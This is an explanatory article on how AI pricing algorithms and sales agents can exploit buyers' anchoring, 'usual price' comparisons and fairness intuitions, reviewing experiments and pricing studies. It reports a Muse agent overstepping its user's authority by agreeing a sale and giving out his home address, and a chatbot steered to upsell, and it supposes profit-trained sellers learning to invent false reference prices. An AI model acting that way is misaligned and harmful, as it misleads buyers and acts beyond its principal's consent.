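# AI sellers that exploit buyers' fairness intuitions and reference points

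## What is an AI seller, and what would it be to exploit a buyer?

An AI seller is any AI system that sets prices or talks to buyers on a seller's behalf. Airlines use them to choose fares, online shops use them to haggle, and individuals have begun to use them to sell their belongings. Buyers rarely have a firm idea of what a thing is worth. They judge a price by their sense of what is fair and by comparing it with other numbers, such as the seller's opening offer, a crossed-out "usual" price or what they paid last time. Human sellers have long used those comparisons to their advantage. It is unsettled how far AI systems do the same, how much sellers gain from it, and which versions of the practice are objectionable.

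### Pricing algorithms and sales agents

A pricing algorithm is software that chooses prices from sales data, without conversation. Delta Air Lines uses one from Fetcherr, whose AI generates fares in real time. In July 2025, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said that Fetcherr helped set fares on 3% of the airline's domestic network and that the goal was 20%, according to Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*. According to a letter to Delta from members of Congress, the airline aimed to reach 20% by the end of 2025 and eventually to extend the system to all its pricing (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2025).

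People disagree about what goes into those fares. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Hauenstein promising investors a price available "to you, the individual", and a Fetcherr blog post, since deleted, about offers that draw on a customer's past purchases. Delta denies that it has ever used, tested or planned individual prices based on personal data. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (Durbin, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Delta, Walmart, Target, Instacart and others to explain how they use such data in pricing. It is on record that AI helps to set Delta's fares, but not that two passengers see different fares because of who they are.

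A sales agent is a language model that talks with a buyer to recommend goods, argue for a purchase or haggle over the price. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it follow instructions, and a company can then make it a sales agent by giving it a goal, facts about the goods and a lowest acceptable price.

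Shops were using haggling chatbots before the current generation of agents. Fortune (2024) described Nibble, a chatbot from a British start-up of the same name. A London software engineer used it to negotiate 8% off a mattress, paying £870. Fortune explained that merchants like the chatbot because they can give discounts only to customers who haggle, rather than to everyone.

Meta's Muse is much more general. It is a language model that runs in a loop, so it can take further steps while its user is doing something else. Meta's September launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that Muse can negotiate for people and lists "selling a car for more" among the results. Within days, a Toronto reviewer, Matt Robb, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. It haggled with a buyer and agreed a price, according to screenshots described by Sood (2026) in *This Meta Muse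 incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house without telling*, and other reporters covered the story because Muse also gave out Robb's home address and the buyer turned up late at night. The case is relevant here because Muse settled a price with a stranger without Robb's knowledge.

The two kinds of AI seller are already becoming harder to separate. Facebook Marketplace has offered both since March 2026, when Meta added a tool that suggests an asking price from similar local listings and another that drafts replies to buyers (Meta, 2026). The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because a pricing algorithm can influence a buyer only through the numbers it displays, while a sales agent can also explain, flatter, concede and complain.

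### What there is to divide

The owner of a used camera would sell it for at least $300, and a buyer would pay at most $500. Economists call these figures reservation prices and the range between them the bargaining range. The $200 difference is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between buyer and seller. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 300 and the buyer gains 500 − *p*, so their gains always total $200.

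At $320 the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $180. At $480 those gains are reversed. Both prefer either deal to no deal, so neither can say the trade itself harmed them. They can still dispute how they arrived at the price and how they split the $200 total gain.

Bargaining is possible because neither the buyer nor the seller knows the other's limit. A seller who knew the buyer's limit was $500 would ask for $499 and wait. Without that knowledge, each side guesses the other's limit and tries to influence the other's guess.

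In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation with language models. The seller model knew an estimated wholesale cost and was told not to sell below it, the buyer model had a budget it was not to exceed, and both could see the retail price. The products were real cars, electronics and houses, but no person bought or sold anything, and the models are now old. When the weakest model was the buyer, swapping the seller model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, whereas swapping the buyer model changed it by at most 2.6 points when the weakest model was the seller. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest margin per sale by holding out for high prices, but it closed so few deals that its total profit suffered.

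The models also sometimes broke their limits, with some sellers going below cost and some buyers going over budget. When a deal falls outside the bargaining range, one side would have done better to walk away.

*Project Deal* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, honoured the deals from one and used the others for comparison. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the selling, and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. That is a large shift of surplus from buyer to seller, but it doesn't show that anyone was exploited, because the larger model may simply have asked for more and conceded less.

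### Where exploitation starts

Exploitation should therefore mean more than getting a high price. An AI seller exploits a buyer when it profits from the buyer's reaction to a number or framing that gives the buyer no true information about the good or the deal.

Suppose the camera's seller says that three others in the same condition sold for $450 last month. If that is true, the buyer has learned something about the market and should take it into account. Now suppose the seller says the camera "usually goes for $700", when nobody has ever paid $700 for one. The buyer, who had been thinking of $400, offers $470 because of the false claim. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the buyer finding out where each number came from. The buyer would still have reason to give the $450 some weight, but no reason to give the $700 any.

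The buyer can do worse than an unfavourable split. The sums above treat the buyer's $500 limit as fixed, but few people have such a figure in mind, and a convincing "usual price" may move it. If the $700 raises the limit to $550 and the camera sells for $530, the buyer has paid $30 more than the camera was worth to them before the seller spoke, which is a loss by their original limit.

A seller can exploit a buyer's sense of fairness in a similar way. In one of the Project Deal transcripts, the agent selling the bike suggested about $75, the buyer's agent replied with $55, and they agreed to "split the difference" at $65. That price is halfway between the two opening offers, which need not be close to halfway between the reservation prices. Under this rule, which sounds even-handed, a seller can get a larger share just by starting higher.

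Often an outsider can't tell whether a seller is exploiting a buyer. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* describes a shopper who bought a dress from the fashion retailer Oh Polly. The original price was £175, the sale price was £88, and Nibble came down to £76. The £175 was useful information if plenty of people had paid it, but if hardly anyone had, it only made £76 look like a bargain. Nothing in the story suggests that the £175 was false, but the shopper would have seen the same three prices either way.

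Three other complaints about sellers tend to get mixed up with this one.

The most obvious way to cheat a buyer is to lie about the product. A seller who hides a cracked lens commits ordinary fraud, because the buyer pays for a better camera than the one that arrives. In exploitation, the camera can be exactly as described. Any false claims are about what other people pay or how generous the seller is being, and sometimes the seller says nothing false.

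An experiment by Zac and Gal shows that a seller can get buyers to spend more without lying. They gave 265 participants €15 each to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. Chatbot users spent more than search users, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average. The items they bought had no better Amazon ratings. Zac and Gal attribute this to which products the chatbots showed and how they described them, "rather than deception in the narrow sense". This is close to exploitation but not the same, because the chatbots changed which item people chose, and nobody negotiated the price of any item. A shopper who saw mostly well-known brands may also have wanted one, and star ratings are a crude measure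 of what an item is worth to its wearer.

Collusion happens between sellers. If all the camera shops in town hold their price at $490, either by agreement or because their algorithms have settled into not undercutting one another, the buyer pays $490 because no shop is cheaper. That is a sensible response to a real fact about the market. The harm comes from a lack of competition, so the remedy is more competition. More competition is less likely to fix exploitation, because a rival shop can also invent a "usual price".

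Charging more to people who value a good more is the hardest of the three to separate from exploitation, because both use the same data. Suppose the camera shop works out that one customer would pay $500 and another $350, and sets personalised prices of $480 and $330. The first customer may resent it, but the shop has misled neither of them, and the second would not have bought a camera at a single price of $480. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study in which Dubé and Misra estimated that personalised prices would raise a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price. They also estimated that consumers as a group would lose 23% of their surplus, even though more than 60% of them would pay less. One can object to that on grounds of privacy or distribution without claiming that anyone was fooled. It becomes exploitation when the shop uses the data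 to work out who will be misled by the $700.

Meeting this definition doesn't by itself make a tactic wrong or illegal. A high opening offer can meet it, yet most people would tolerate one at a flea market. Deciding where legitimate bargaining ends also takes a moral judgment.

### What software adds to an old trick

A good market trader knows most of these moves already. Software changes how quickly a seller can discover which ones work, and on whom.

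Suppose a phrase raises the share of buyers who accept $450 for the camera from 50% to 52%. No shopkeeper would notice. Detecting a difference that small by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect) takes about 9,800 buyers who hear the phrase and 9,800 who don't. A clerk who serves 20 people a day would need nearly three years to reach that many, while a website with 20,000 visitors a day could do it in one day and run other tests at the same time. Retailers already experiment with the price itself this way, as Instacart did with groceries until December 2025, according to AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

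Small gains are also worth having at that scale. An extra $5 on a camera would hardly cover the cost of training a clerk to use a new sales pitch. Over a million sales it adds up to $5 million, and an AI seller can repeat the pitch for almost nothing.

A sales agent can also fit its tactic to the buyer, whereas a printed price tag is the same for everyone. The agent might offer to meet halfway if a buyer talks about fairness, or point out how much everything has gone up if the buyer mentions last year's price.

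An AI seller can learn to exploit buyers without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, gets a numerical score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score is profit, training reinforces an invented "usual price" that sells cameras just as it reinforces an honest, helpful description that sells them. The definition of exploitation therefore leaves out intent, because a program could learn the tactic without its owner knowing, and the buyer would still lose money.

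Buyers can use software too, but it is unclear how much that reduces the seller's advantage. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the choice of seller model mattered far more than the choice of buyer model. Anthropic found almost no such imbalance among its employees' agents. The larger model got $2.68 more for an item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Anthropic used newer models and people's real belongings, so its result is probably the better guide to bargaining between two agents. Neither study tested a person haggling alone against a machine, as Nibble's customers do and as the man who came for Robb's keyboard presumably did.

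## How does the first number in a negotiation move the final price?

The camera's seller will usually do better by opening at $480 than at $420, provided the buyer stays to bargain. Part of the reason is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates and offers to move towards a number they saw earlier. Some anchoring experiments use plainly meaningless numbers, while others use asking prices, which may contain real information about the good.

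### From a wheel of fortune to a keyboard

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known demonstration of this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65.

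Researchers often measure an anchor's effect by dividing the gap between the two groups' answers by the gap between the anchors. Here the gaps are 20 and 55 points, which gives 36%. People who ignored the anchor would score 0%, and people who repeated it would score 100%.

In a setting closer to a sale, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Everyone received the same information except for the listing price, which ranged from $119,900 to $149,900. Agents who saw the lowest listing price valued the house at about $114,000 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at about $129,000. The difference between their valuations was nearly 50% of the difference between the listing prices. A later paper, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reported a figure of 67% for agents. Agents don't seem to notice the effect. In a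 similar experiment described by interest.co.nz, 81% of them said the listing price had no effect on their judgement, compared with 63% of people outside the trade.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, studied spending rather than estimates. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then wrote down the most they would pay. A random draw turned some answers into real purchases, under rules that gave students a reason to state their true limits.

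Students with digits in the top fifth bid an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid an average of $16. If the digits in those groups averaged about 90 and 10, each extra dollar in the meaningless price added roughly 50 cents to the bid. The effect was largest for the keyboard, and the same calculation for the chocolates gives 14 cents.

Whatever their digits, more than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and his co-authors inferred that people have a range of acceptable prices for a product, that an arbitrary number can determine which price in that range they choose, and that they then keep later choices consistent with the first. That would explain how a seller's number can shift the camera buyer's $500 limit.

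### When a buyer should move

A buyer who has a rough idea of what a camera is worth and then sees a number should combine the two. If the buyer's estimate is *m* and the number is *a*, the sensible new estimate is *m* + *w*(*a* − *m*), where the weight *w* depends on how reliable each source is. In the simplest model, *w* equals *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²), where *s* is the typical error in the buyer's estimate and *t* is the typical error in the number.

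Suppose the buyer guesses $400, give or take $50, and learns that similar cameras have sold for $450, a figure that is also accurate to within about $50. Then *w* is one half and the buyer should move to $425. A number from a wheel of fortune has no connection with the camera, so *w* should be zero.

An asking price is partial evidence of what an item is worth. The seller of a used camera knows it better than the buyer does, so a high price may reflect its good condition, but it may also reflect the seller's wish for more money. If sellers generally ask for 20% more than they expect to get, an asking price of $480 suggests a value of $400, and a buyer who already thought the camera was worth $400 has no reason to change that estimate.

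An owner who lists a house at $149,900 may know something about it, so it could have been reasonable for the estate agents to move their estimates somewhat toward that price. The experiment shows that they relied on the listing price much more than they thought they did, but it can't show how much they should have relied on it.

An AI seller could further weaken the link between price and quality. If a program opens high whatever the camera's condition, because high openings have earned more in the past, its opening price is hardly a better guide to value than a random number from the wheel. Buyers who give that price as much weight as an ordinary asking price deserves will overpay.

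### Repeating the experiments with prices

The social security result has not replicated well at its original size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tested willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept payment (WTA) in four laboratory experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the one closest to the original, 78 students generated a random number on a computer and bid for six goods. Those with numbers of 80 or more bid an average of $28 for a cordless keyboard, while those with numbers below 20 bid an average of $31.

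The correlations between number and bid were close to zero for all six goods. In the original study they ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, and if the true correlation were that strong, a sample of 78 students would very rarely produce a result so near zero. When students instead named the price at which they would sell, those with high numbers asked for slightly more. Fudenberg and his co-authors found no effect when they replaced the goods with simple lotteries. They concluded that anchoring is real but small, and that it fades when people know what they are valuing.

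The source of the number may explain some of the difference. A number a computer has just produced is harder to mistake for a hint than a social security number an experimenter has asked for. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Chapman and Johnson in which a third of participants thought this kind of anchor was informative. In another of those experiments, 57% thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them.

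Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another experiment from *Coherent Arbitrariness*. In the original, people heard an unpleasant noise, considered hearing it again for either 10 or 50 cents, and then named the payment they would need. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10. In the repeat, the gap was 29%, about half as large as in the original and too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

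Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the repeat experiment's result was also too uncertain to rule out a substantial effect. Nearly half of the payments people asked for were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down, and rounding to 5 cents could have hidden even a doubling of the amount. They are right that the repeat settles little, but their objection doesn't apply to the keyboard bids, which were well above zero.

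Larger reviews help reconcile these results. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors and finds an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. It remains large after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is random.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed the analysis in advance) with 1,968 participants. The experiment varied the conditions directly and, like the review, found weaker anchoring when the number was a poorer guide to the answer. The review finds smaller effects when people have something at stake, but in the experiment financial incentives made little or no difference.

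So an invented "usual price" should be more dangerous to a buyer than a random number. Buyers are right to consider real usual prices, and the seller profits when they mistake the invented one for real.

### Opening offers and walk-outs

In a negotiation, the anchor comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. In three experiments by Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), participants bargained as buyers and sellers, in one case over a pharmaceutical plant. The side that made the first offer got the better price in all three, and higher opening offers went with higher final prices. Anchoring doesn't explain all of that correlation, because a seller who opens high may also have a higher minimum price or more patience, and a buyer may reasonably take a high opening offer as a sign that other buyers are waiting.

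*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, whoever moved first did better by 0.42 standard deviations. However, studies that found no advantage seem to be missing from the published record, and two methods of correcting for this reduce the figure to −0.03 and 0.10. Making an ambitious opening offer instead of a moderate one had a much bigger effect, of 1.14 standard deviations. One of the corrections halves that to 0.56, with a margin of error that just includes zero. A seller probably gains more from making an ambitious opening offer than from moving first.

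Ambitious openings also make negotiations more likely to end without a deal. Across the seven studies that measured this, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which by a standard conversion roughly doubles the odds of failure. If 20% of negotiations fail after a moderate opening, about 35% would fail after an ambitious one. Many experiments leave failed negotiations out when they report prices, which makes ambitious openings look better than they are.

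A higher opening price can still earn the seller more, even if fewer negotiations end in a sale. Suppose that opening at $480 instead of $420 raises the average agreed price for the camera from $390 to $420. If the seller's lower limit is $300, its average gain per sale rises from $90 to $120. If the share of negotiations that end in a sale drops from 80% to 65%, the average gain per negotiation still rises from $72 to $78. If the share drops to 60%, the average gain is $72 again. An AI seller with enough customers can find the point where a higher opening stops earning more by trying different opening prices.

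This calculation leaves out buyers who pay the higher price but resent it. Petrowsky and his co-authors found that people were less satisfied after receiving an ambitious opening offer. They also cite *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) as evidence that such people become less willing to bargain with the same party again. That should discourage ambitious offers from a shop with regular customers more than from someone selling a single camera.

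To find out what caused these effects, Petrowsky's team ran two new experiments. In one, 1,052 people played the buyer of the pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million, and received a scripted opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. The seller refused every counteroffer below its opening price. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angrier, and this anger accounted for the greater risk that talks would break down. Nearly all the evidence on first offers comes from laboratory games, classroom exercises and scenarios like this one; only 8 of the 374 effects in the combined analysis came from other settings.

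### Why the number pulls

Researchers still disagree about why the first number affects the final price. Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring as adjustment that stops too soon. In their account, a buyer who hears $480 and thinks it's too high works downwards and stops at the first price that seems plausible. If any price between $380 and $440 would seem plausible, the buyer ends up near $440. After an opening price below that range, the same buyer would work upwards and end up near $380.

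This account predicts that people move in one direction, away from the anchor, and that distracted people stop sooner. In the preregistered experiment, anchoring was stronger when participants had other things to keep in mind, which supports the prediction about distraction. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence of one-way movement, and recommends dropping the current version of the theory while keeping the broader idea of adjustment.

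Mussweiler and Strack proposed that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. Someone who considers whether a camera is worth $480 looks for reasons it might be, and thinks of the sharp lens more than the worn grip. In an example from HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, a low suggested price led mechanics valuing a car to dwell on its worn belts and ailing clutch and overlook its low mileage. If this is right, an anchor should change the buyer's opinion of the good as well as their offer, and contrary facts should weaken the anchor's effect.

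The evidence on this theory conflicts. In the plant experiment, buyers who agreed that the first offer had made them think of the plant's benefits made higher counteroffers, and Petrowsky and colleagues concluded that selective recall caused the effect. But they asked buyers about this after the last counteroffer, so some buyers may have been justifying what they had already offered. The results of the preregistered experiment fit adjustment better than selective recall.

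Frederick and Mochon (2012) argued that the anchor distorts the scale on which people answer. After a buyer thinks about $480, $400 sounds modest, so the buyer names a larger figure without thinking any better of the camera. If so, the effect should disappear when the buyer chooses between the camera and a pair of binoculars, or marks the camera's value on a line without numbers. Anchoring did disappear in two of the studies in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, one with a visual scale and the other with a choice between two options. Those formats also let people answer faster, so the result is suggestive at best.

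### What weakens the pull

Knowing about the product helps buyers resist an anchor. In the preregistered experiment, people who felt they knew more about a question relied less on the anchor, although the estate agents show that even experts can be anchored. An AI seller could therefore look for buyers who are new to cameras or in a hurry. It would probably gain less by looking for people who are easily anchored in general. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing tests can't reliably measure such a trait.

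The best-known remedy is to list reasons why the number is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) showed car experts an old car, suggested a high or a low value for it, and asked some of them why that value might be wrong. The suggestion influenced those experts much less. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the preregistered experiment both find that similar remedies reduce anchoring. These results don't show which theory is right, because listing objections could either bring new facts to mind or keep the buyer adjusting for longer.

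Galinsky and Mussweiler similarly found that the advantage of making the first offer in bargaining disappeared when the other side focused on the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's limit or their own target price. The camera buyer can therefore ask what the seller would do if nobody paid $480, and settle on a target before replying. This is easier away from the conversation, because a sales agent can answer each objection with another reason why the camera is worth the money.

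## Why does a higher "usual price" make the same price feel better?

A stated "usual price" can act as an anchor and raise the buyer's estimate of what the camera is worth. It can also persuade a buyer whose estimate hasn't changed, because people like to feel they are getting a good deal.

### The value of the deal

The economist Richard Thaler gave this idea a simple form in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), proposing that buyers judge a purchase by the sum of two kinds of value. Acquisition utility is what the good is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. Transaction utility is the reference price, meaning whatever price the buyer treats as normal, minus the price paid.

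Suppose the camera costs $450 and the buyer would pay at most $500, so acquisition utility is $50. If the seller says the usual price is $460, transaction utility adds $10, for a total of $60. If the seller says it is $650, transaction utility adds $200, for a total of $250, even though the camera, its price and the buyer's opinion of it are the same.

This buyer is better off buying at either usual price, but for a buyer who values the camera at only $430, acquisition utility is −$20. With a usual price of $460, the second buyer's total utility is −$10, so they don't buy. With a usual price of $650, the total is $180, so they buy and pay $20 more than the camera is worth to them. These totals count a dollar of perceived savings as much as a dollar of the camera's value, which probably gives the savings too much weight. But even if savings count for only a fifth as much, the total is −$18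 with the lower usual price and $20 with the higher one, so the higher one still leads the second buyer to buy.

Thaler's best-known evidence comes from asking people to imagine lying on a beach on a hot day, wanting a cold bottle of their favourite beer. A friend offers to fetch one from the only place nearby that sells it, but will buy it only if it costs no more than the price they name. When the place was a fancy resort hotel, the median answer was $2.65. When it was a small, run-down grocery store, the median was $1.50. They would drink the same beer on the beach either way, so the hotel's surroundings added nothing to it. Thaler's explanation is that people expect a hotel to charge more. At $2, the typical respondent would buy the beer from the hotel but not from the store. The question was hypothetical, so the gap might be smaller when people spend their own money.

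Huang (2018), in *The Thrill of the Deal*, tested the idea with real payments. The 178 students decided whether to buy imaginary products, each worth $9 to them, at prices between $6.72 and $8.42. A student who bought at $8.42 earned 58 cents, and one who refused earned nothing, so buying always earned more. In most rounds the screen also showed an "original price", which Huang set at random and which had no effect on earnings.

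Students bought 83% of the time when they saw no original price. An original price that made the offer look like a 10% discount raised that rate by 3.8 percentage points, and an apparent 40% discount raised it by 10.7 points. The students knew what each product was worth, so they can't have taken the original price as a sign of quality.

The apparent discounts did these students no harm, since every extra purchase earned them money. But a preference for discounts can lose buyers money. In Huang's second game, students had a $5 coupon and a choice of two products, and almost 30% of the time they chose the product that used the whole coupon even though the other would have earned them more.

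### Why a mark-up matters more than a discount

Huang found that purchases fell by 20.4 percentage points when the original price made the offer look like a 10% mark-up, more than five times as much as they rose when it looked like a 10% discount. Part of the difference arises because a purchase rate of 83% can't rise by 20 points. But the imbalance also appeared at the highest price, where only 66% bought when no original price was shown, leaving more room for an increase.

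People mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) argue that buyers count paying more than they expected as a loss, but not spending they had planned.

Huang estimated that students would give up about 78 cents of earnings to avoid a dollar of apparent mark-up. In a second group of 180 students, the screen also showed how much they would earn by buying, and the figure fell to about 37 cents. Showing students their earnings, which they could easily have worked out themselves, removed only about half of the effect.

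A buyer who remembers the camera costing $400 will see $450 as a mark-up, and is therefore harder to sell to than a buyer with no price in mind. A convincing claim that the camera is "usually $650" would be especially useful to the seller if it replaced that memory.

### Where a reference price comes from

Buyers can get their idea of a usual price from memory, but memory is unreliable. Armstrong and Chen (2017), in *Discount Pricing*, cite evidence that past prices influence what buyers regard as normal, along with surveys in which many shoppers can't recall what a product used to cost. They point out that a "was" price solves this problem because the seller supplies the past price. A pricing algorithm can also influence what regular customers remember through the prices it charges them over time.

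Buyers also judge a price by its surroundings. Using sales records from a fashion company's outlet stores, Ngwe (2014) found in *Essays on Price Discrimination* that a discount attracted buyers more strongly when it was above the median discount in the same store that week. Thaler thought that fairness was the most important influence on the reference price, and that fairness depended largely on the seller's costs. That would explain why people accept a higher price for the same beer from a resort hotel, which plainly costs more to run than a grocery store.

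Kőszegi and Rabin propose that the reference point is what the buyer recently expected, including both the price and the chance of buying at all. Suppose the camera is worth $500 to a buyer who had fully expected to get it for $300. In addition to the ordinary value of the camera and the money, this buyer feels each gain relative to expectations at its dollar value and each loss at twice that, using weights chosen only for illustration.

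The seller now asks for a higher price, *P*. If the buyer accepts, the ordinary gain is 500 − *P*, but paying more than expected feels like a further loss of 2(*P* − 300). If the buyer walks away, keeping the $300 feels like a gain of 300, but not getting the camera feels like a loss of 1,000, for a total of −700. Accepting is better as long as *P* is below $600. If the buyer had expected to pay $240, the limit would be $580. Among buyers who expect to buy, those who expect a higher price will pay more, which Kőszegi and Rabin call the comparison effect.

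Both limits are above $500, the camera's worth to the buyer, because the buyer has come to count on having the camera and will pay to avoid losing it. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect and use it to explain why some car dealers promise a very low price, then try to raise it once the customer is used to the idea of buying. They add that the trick can backfire because of the comparison effect, since a lower promised price makes the real one look worse.

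This theory concerns expectations that the buyer held before the decision. Read strictly, it doesn't explain a crossed-out price on a tag, because someone who first thinks of buying a camera on seeing "was $650, now $450" had no earlier expectation about the price. It fits better when the buyer saw the higher price in an advertisement last week, or when a sales agent mentions $650 early in a long conversation and comes down to $450 later.

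### What displayed prices do to sales

The outlet stores in Ngwe's study sold two types of goods. Some had first been offered at full price in the company's main stores. The company made the others only for its outlets and gave them list prices that nobody ever paid. These outlet-only goods had an average list price of $309 and an average selling price of $123.

Ngwe estimated that cutting the selling price by $1 had about the same effect on demand as raising the list price by $5 or $6. If the same ratio held for the camera, raising its "usual price" from $460 to $650 would help sales about as much as a $35 price cut, and it would cost the seller nothing. Buyers gave the list prices of outlet-only goods just 11% less weight than those of goods that had been in the main stores.

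Better goods tend to have higher list prices, so it is hard to separate the effect of list price from that of quality in sales data. To address this, Ngwe used the list prices of other types of products from the same collection, assuming these were unrelated to the goods' unseen quality. If some collections were more attractive overall, the estimate of 20 cents is too high.

The University of Florida's *Score a discount on Amazon?* (2022) describes a study in which Jinhong Xie and two colleagues followed more than 1,700 vacuum cleaners on Amazon in 2016 and 2017. When a list price newly appeared beside a product, the selling price usually fell or stayed the same, but in 28% of cases it rose, by an average of 23%. Shoppers in those cases saw an apparent discount on a vacuum cleaner that had been cheaper the day before. These products still gained a 15% advantage in sales rank, which the researchers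 used as a stand-in for sales. Days later, the selling price dropped and the list price disappeared. Without an experiment, it is hard to rule out that sellers may have picked moments when demand was about to rise anyway.

The list prices in the Amazon study could have been true. Amazon's stated policy, quoted by the US consumer group Consumers' Checkbook, is to display a list price, except on books, only if its customers have paid that price or more, or other retailers have asked it, within at least the past 90 days. The timing misled buyers by suggesting that the price had just fallen. A seller can therefore exploit buyers with a true list price if the way it appears misleads them about the deal.

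A buyer may enjoy a false bargain, but Armstrong and Chen find it unpalatable that a seller could make people better off just by misreporting its old prices. The pleasure also seems to depend on the buyer not knowing where the "usual price" came from. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023) came close to testing this in *The Power of Revealing True Prices*, with an experiment on 900 people whose pay depended on their choices. An advertised regular price made them significantly more likely to buy. That effect disappeared when the label also gave the "true normal price", the one the shop had charged most often over the past three months.

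Huang's students responded to the original price even though they knew it didn't affect their earnings. This is compatible with Staelin's result, because Huang had truthfully told the students that other participants had been offered the product at that price. They had a real comparison to enjoy, whereas Staelin's buyers learned from the true normal price that their comparison had no basis.

Most shoppers already suspect that some discounts are fake, and with good reason. In YouGov's *Deceptive deals or real savings*, 51% of consumers across 17 countries said that brands regularly use fake discounts, and another 30% said that they do so occasionally. Consumers' Checkbook tracked prices at 25 large US retailers for six months, and at most of them the tracked products were on "sale" more than half of the time, according to beSpacific's *Sale Prices Are Usually Fake Discounts*. But a shopper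 can know that fake discounts are common without knowing whether this camera has ever sold for $650.

### When a high former price is good news

Armstrong and Chen show that even a sensible buyer might respond to a "was" price, because a high former price can be evidence of quality. If people who know about cameras were paying $650 for this one last month, it is probably a good camera.

It is unclear how much of the effect comes from this kind of reasoning. Such reasoning can't explain Huang's results, since every product was worth $9. Ngwe found that repeat customers responded more to list prices than first-time customers did, which is odd if the prices mainly inform people who don't know the goods. But people who love a bargain may be more likely to return to an outlet store. Some buyers probably do infer quality from a list price, and a false one harms them most.

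Armstrong and Chen work through an example, given here with prices in dollars. A firm chooses how good a camera to make. It sells the camera first to enthusiasts, who can judge its quality, and later to an equal number of casual buyers, who can't. Any camera is worth half as much to a casual buyer as to an enthusiast. Better cameras cost more to develop, and each improvement in quality costs more than the last.

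If the firm has to report its earlier price honestly, it makes a camera worth $750 to enthusiasts and charges them that much. It then offers the camera to casual buyers at $375, which is what it is worth to them. The high launch price is good evidence of the camera's quality, because enthusiasts wouldn't have paid it for a bad camera.

Suppose the firm can lie and casual buyers believe it. It no longer needs a good camera to impress them, so it makes a cheaper one that is worth $500 to enthusiasts and launches it at that price. Later it puts up a sign saying "Was $1,000, now $500," though the price hasn't changed. Casual buyers infer that enthusiasts paid $1,000 and that the camera must therefore be worth $500 to them, so they buy it. It is worth only $250 to them, so each loses $250. The firm's profit is a third higher than under the honest rule. It doesn't claim a past price above $1,000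 because casual buyers know that a camera that good would cost too much to develop.

The buyers' only mistake is to trust the "usual price" on the sign. Everything they infer from it would be correct if it were true, so better reasoning would not help them. Trusting it is not absurd for people who assume that the law already prevents false price claims.

Casual buyers who distrust every "was" price sign avoid the loss but don't get the better camera. The firm charges them $250 for the cheaper one and has no reason to develop the $750 version, because it can't convince them that it has. An honest firm in this position would welcome a rule against false "was" prices.

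Requiring a shop to report its earlier price truthfully can also reduce the total value of the trade. In Armstrong and Chen's other model, a shop has a single camera whose quality it doesn't know. An early shopper can judge the quality, and a later one can't. If the early shopper turns the camera down, that suggests poor quality, but less strongly if the price was high. A shop that has to report its first price truthfully therefore has a reason to set it higher. In their numerical example, with qualities worth anywhere from nothing to $1,000, the first price is $667 under the rule and $571 when the later shopper ignores the shop's claims. At the higher price, the camera goes more often to the later shopper, who values it less. The rule still protects a trusting later shopper from overpaying.

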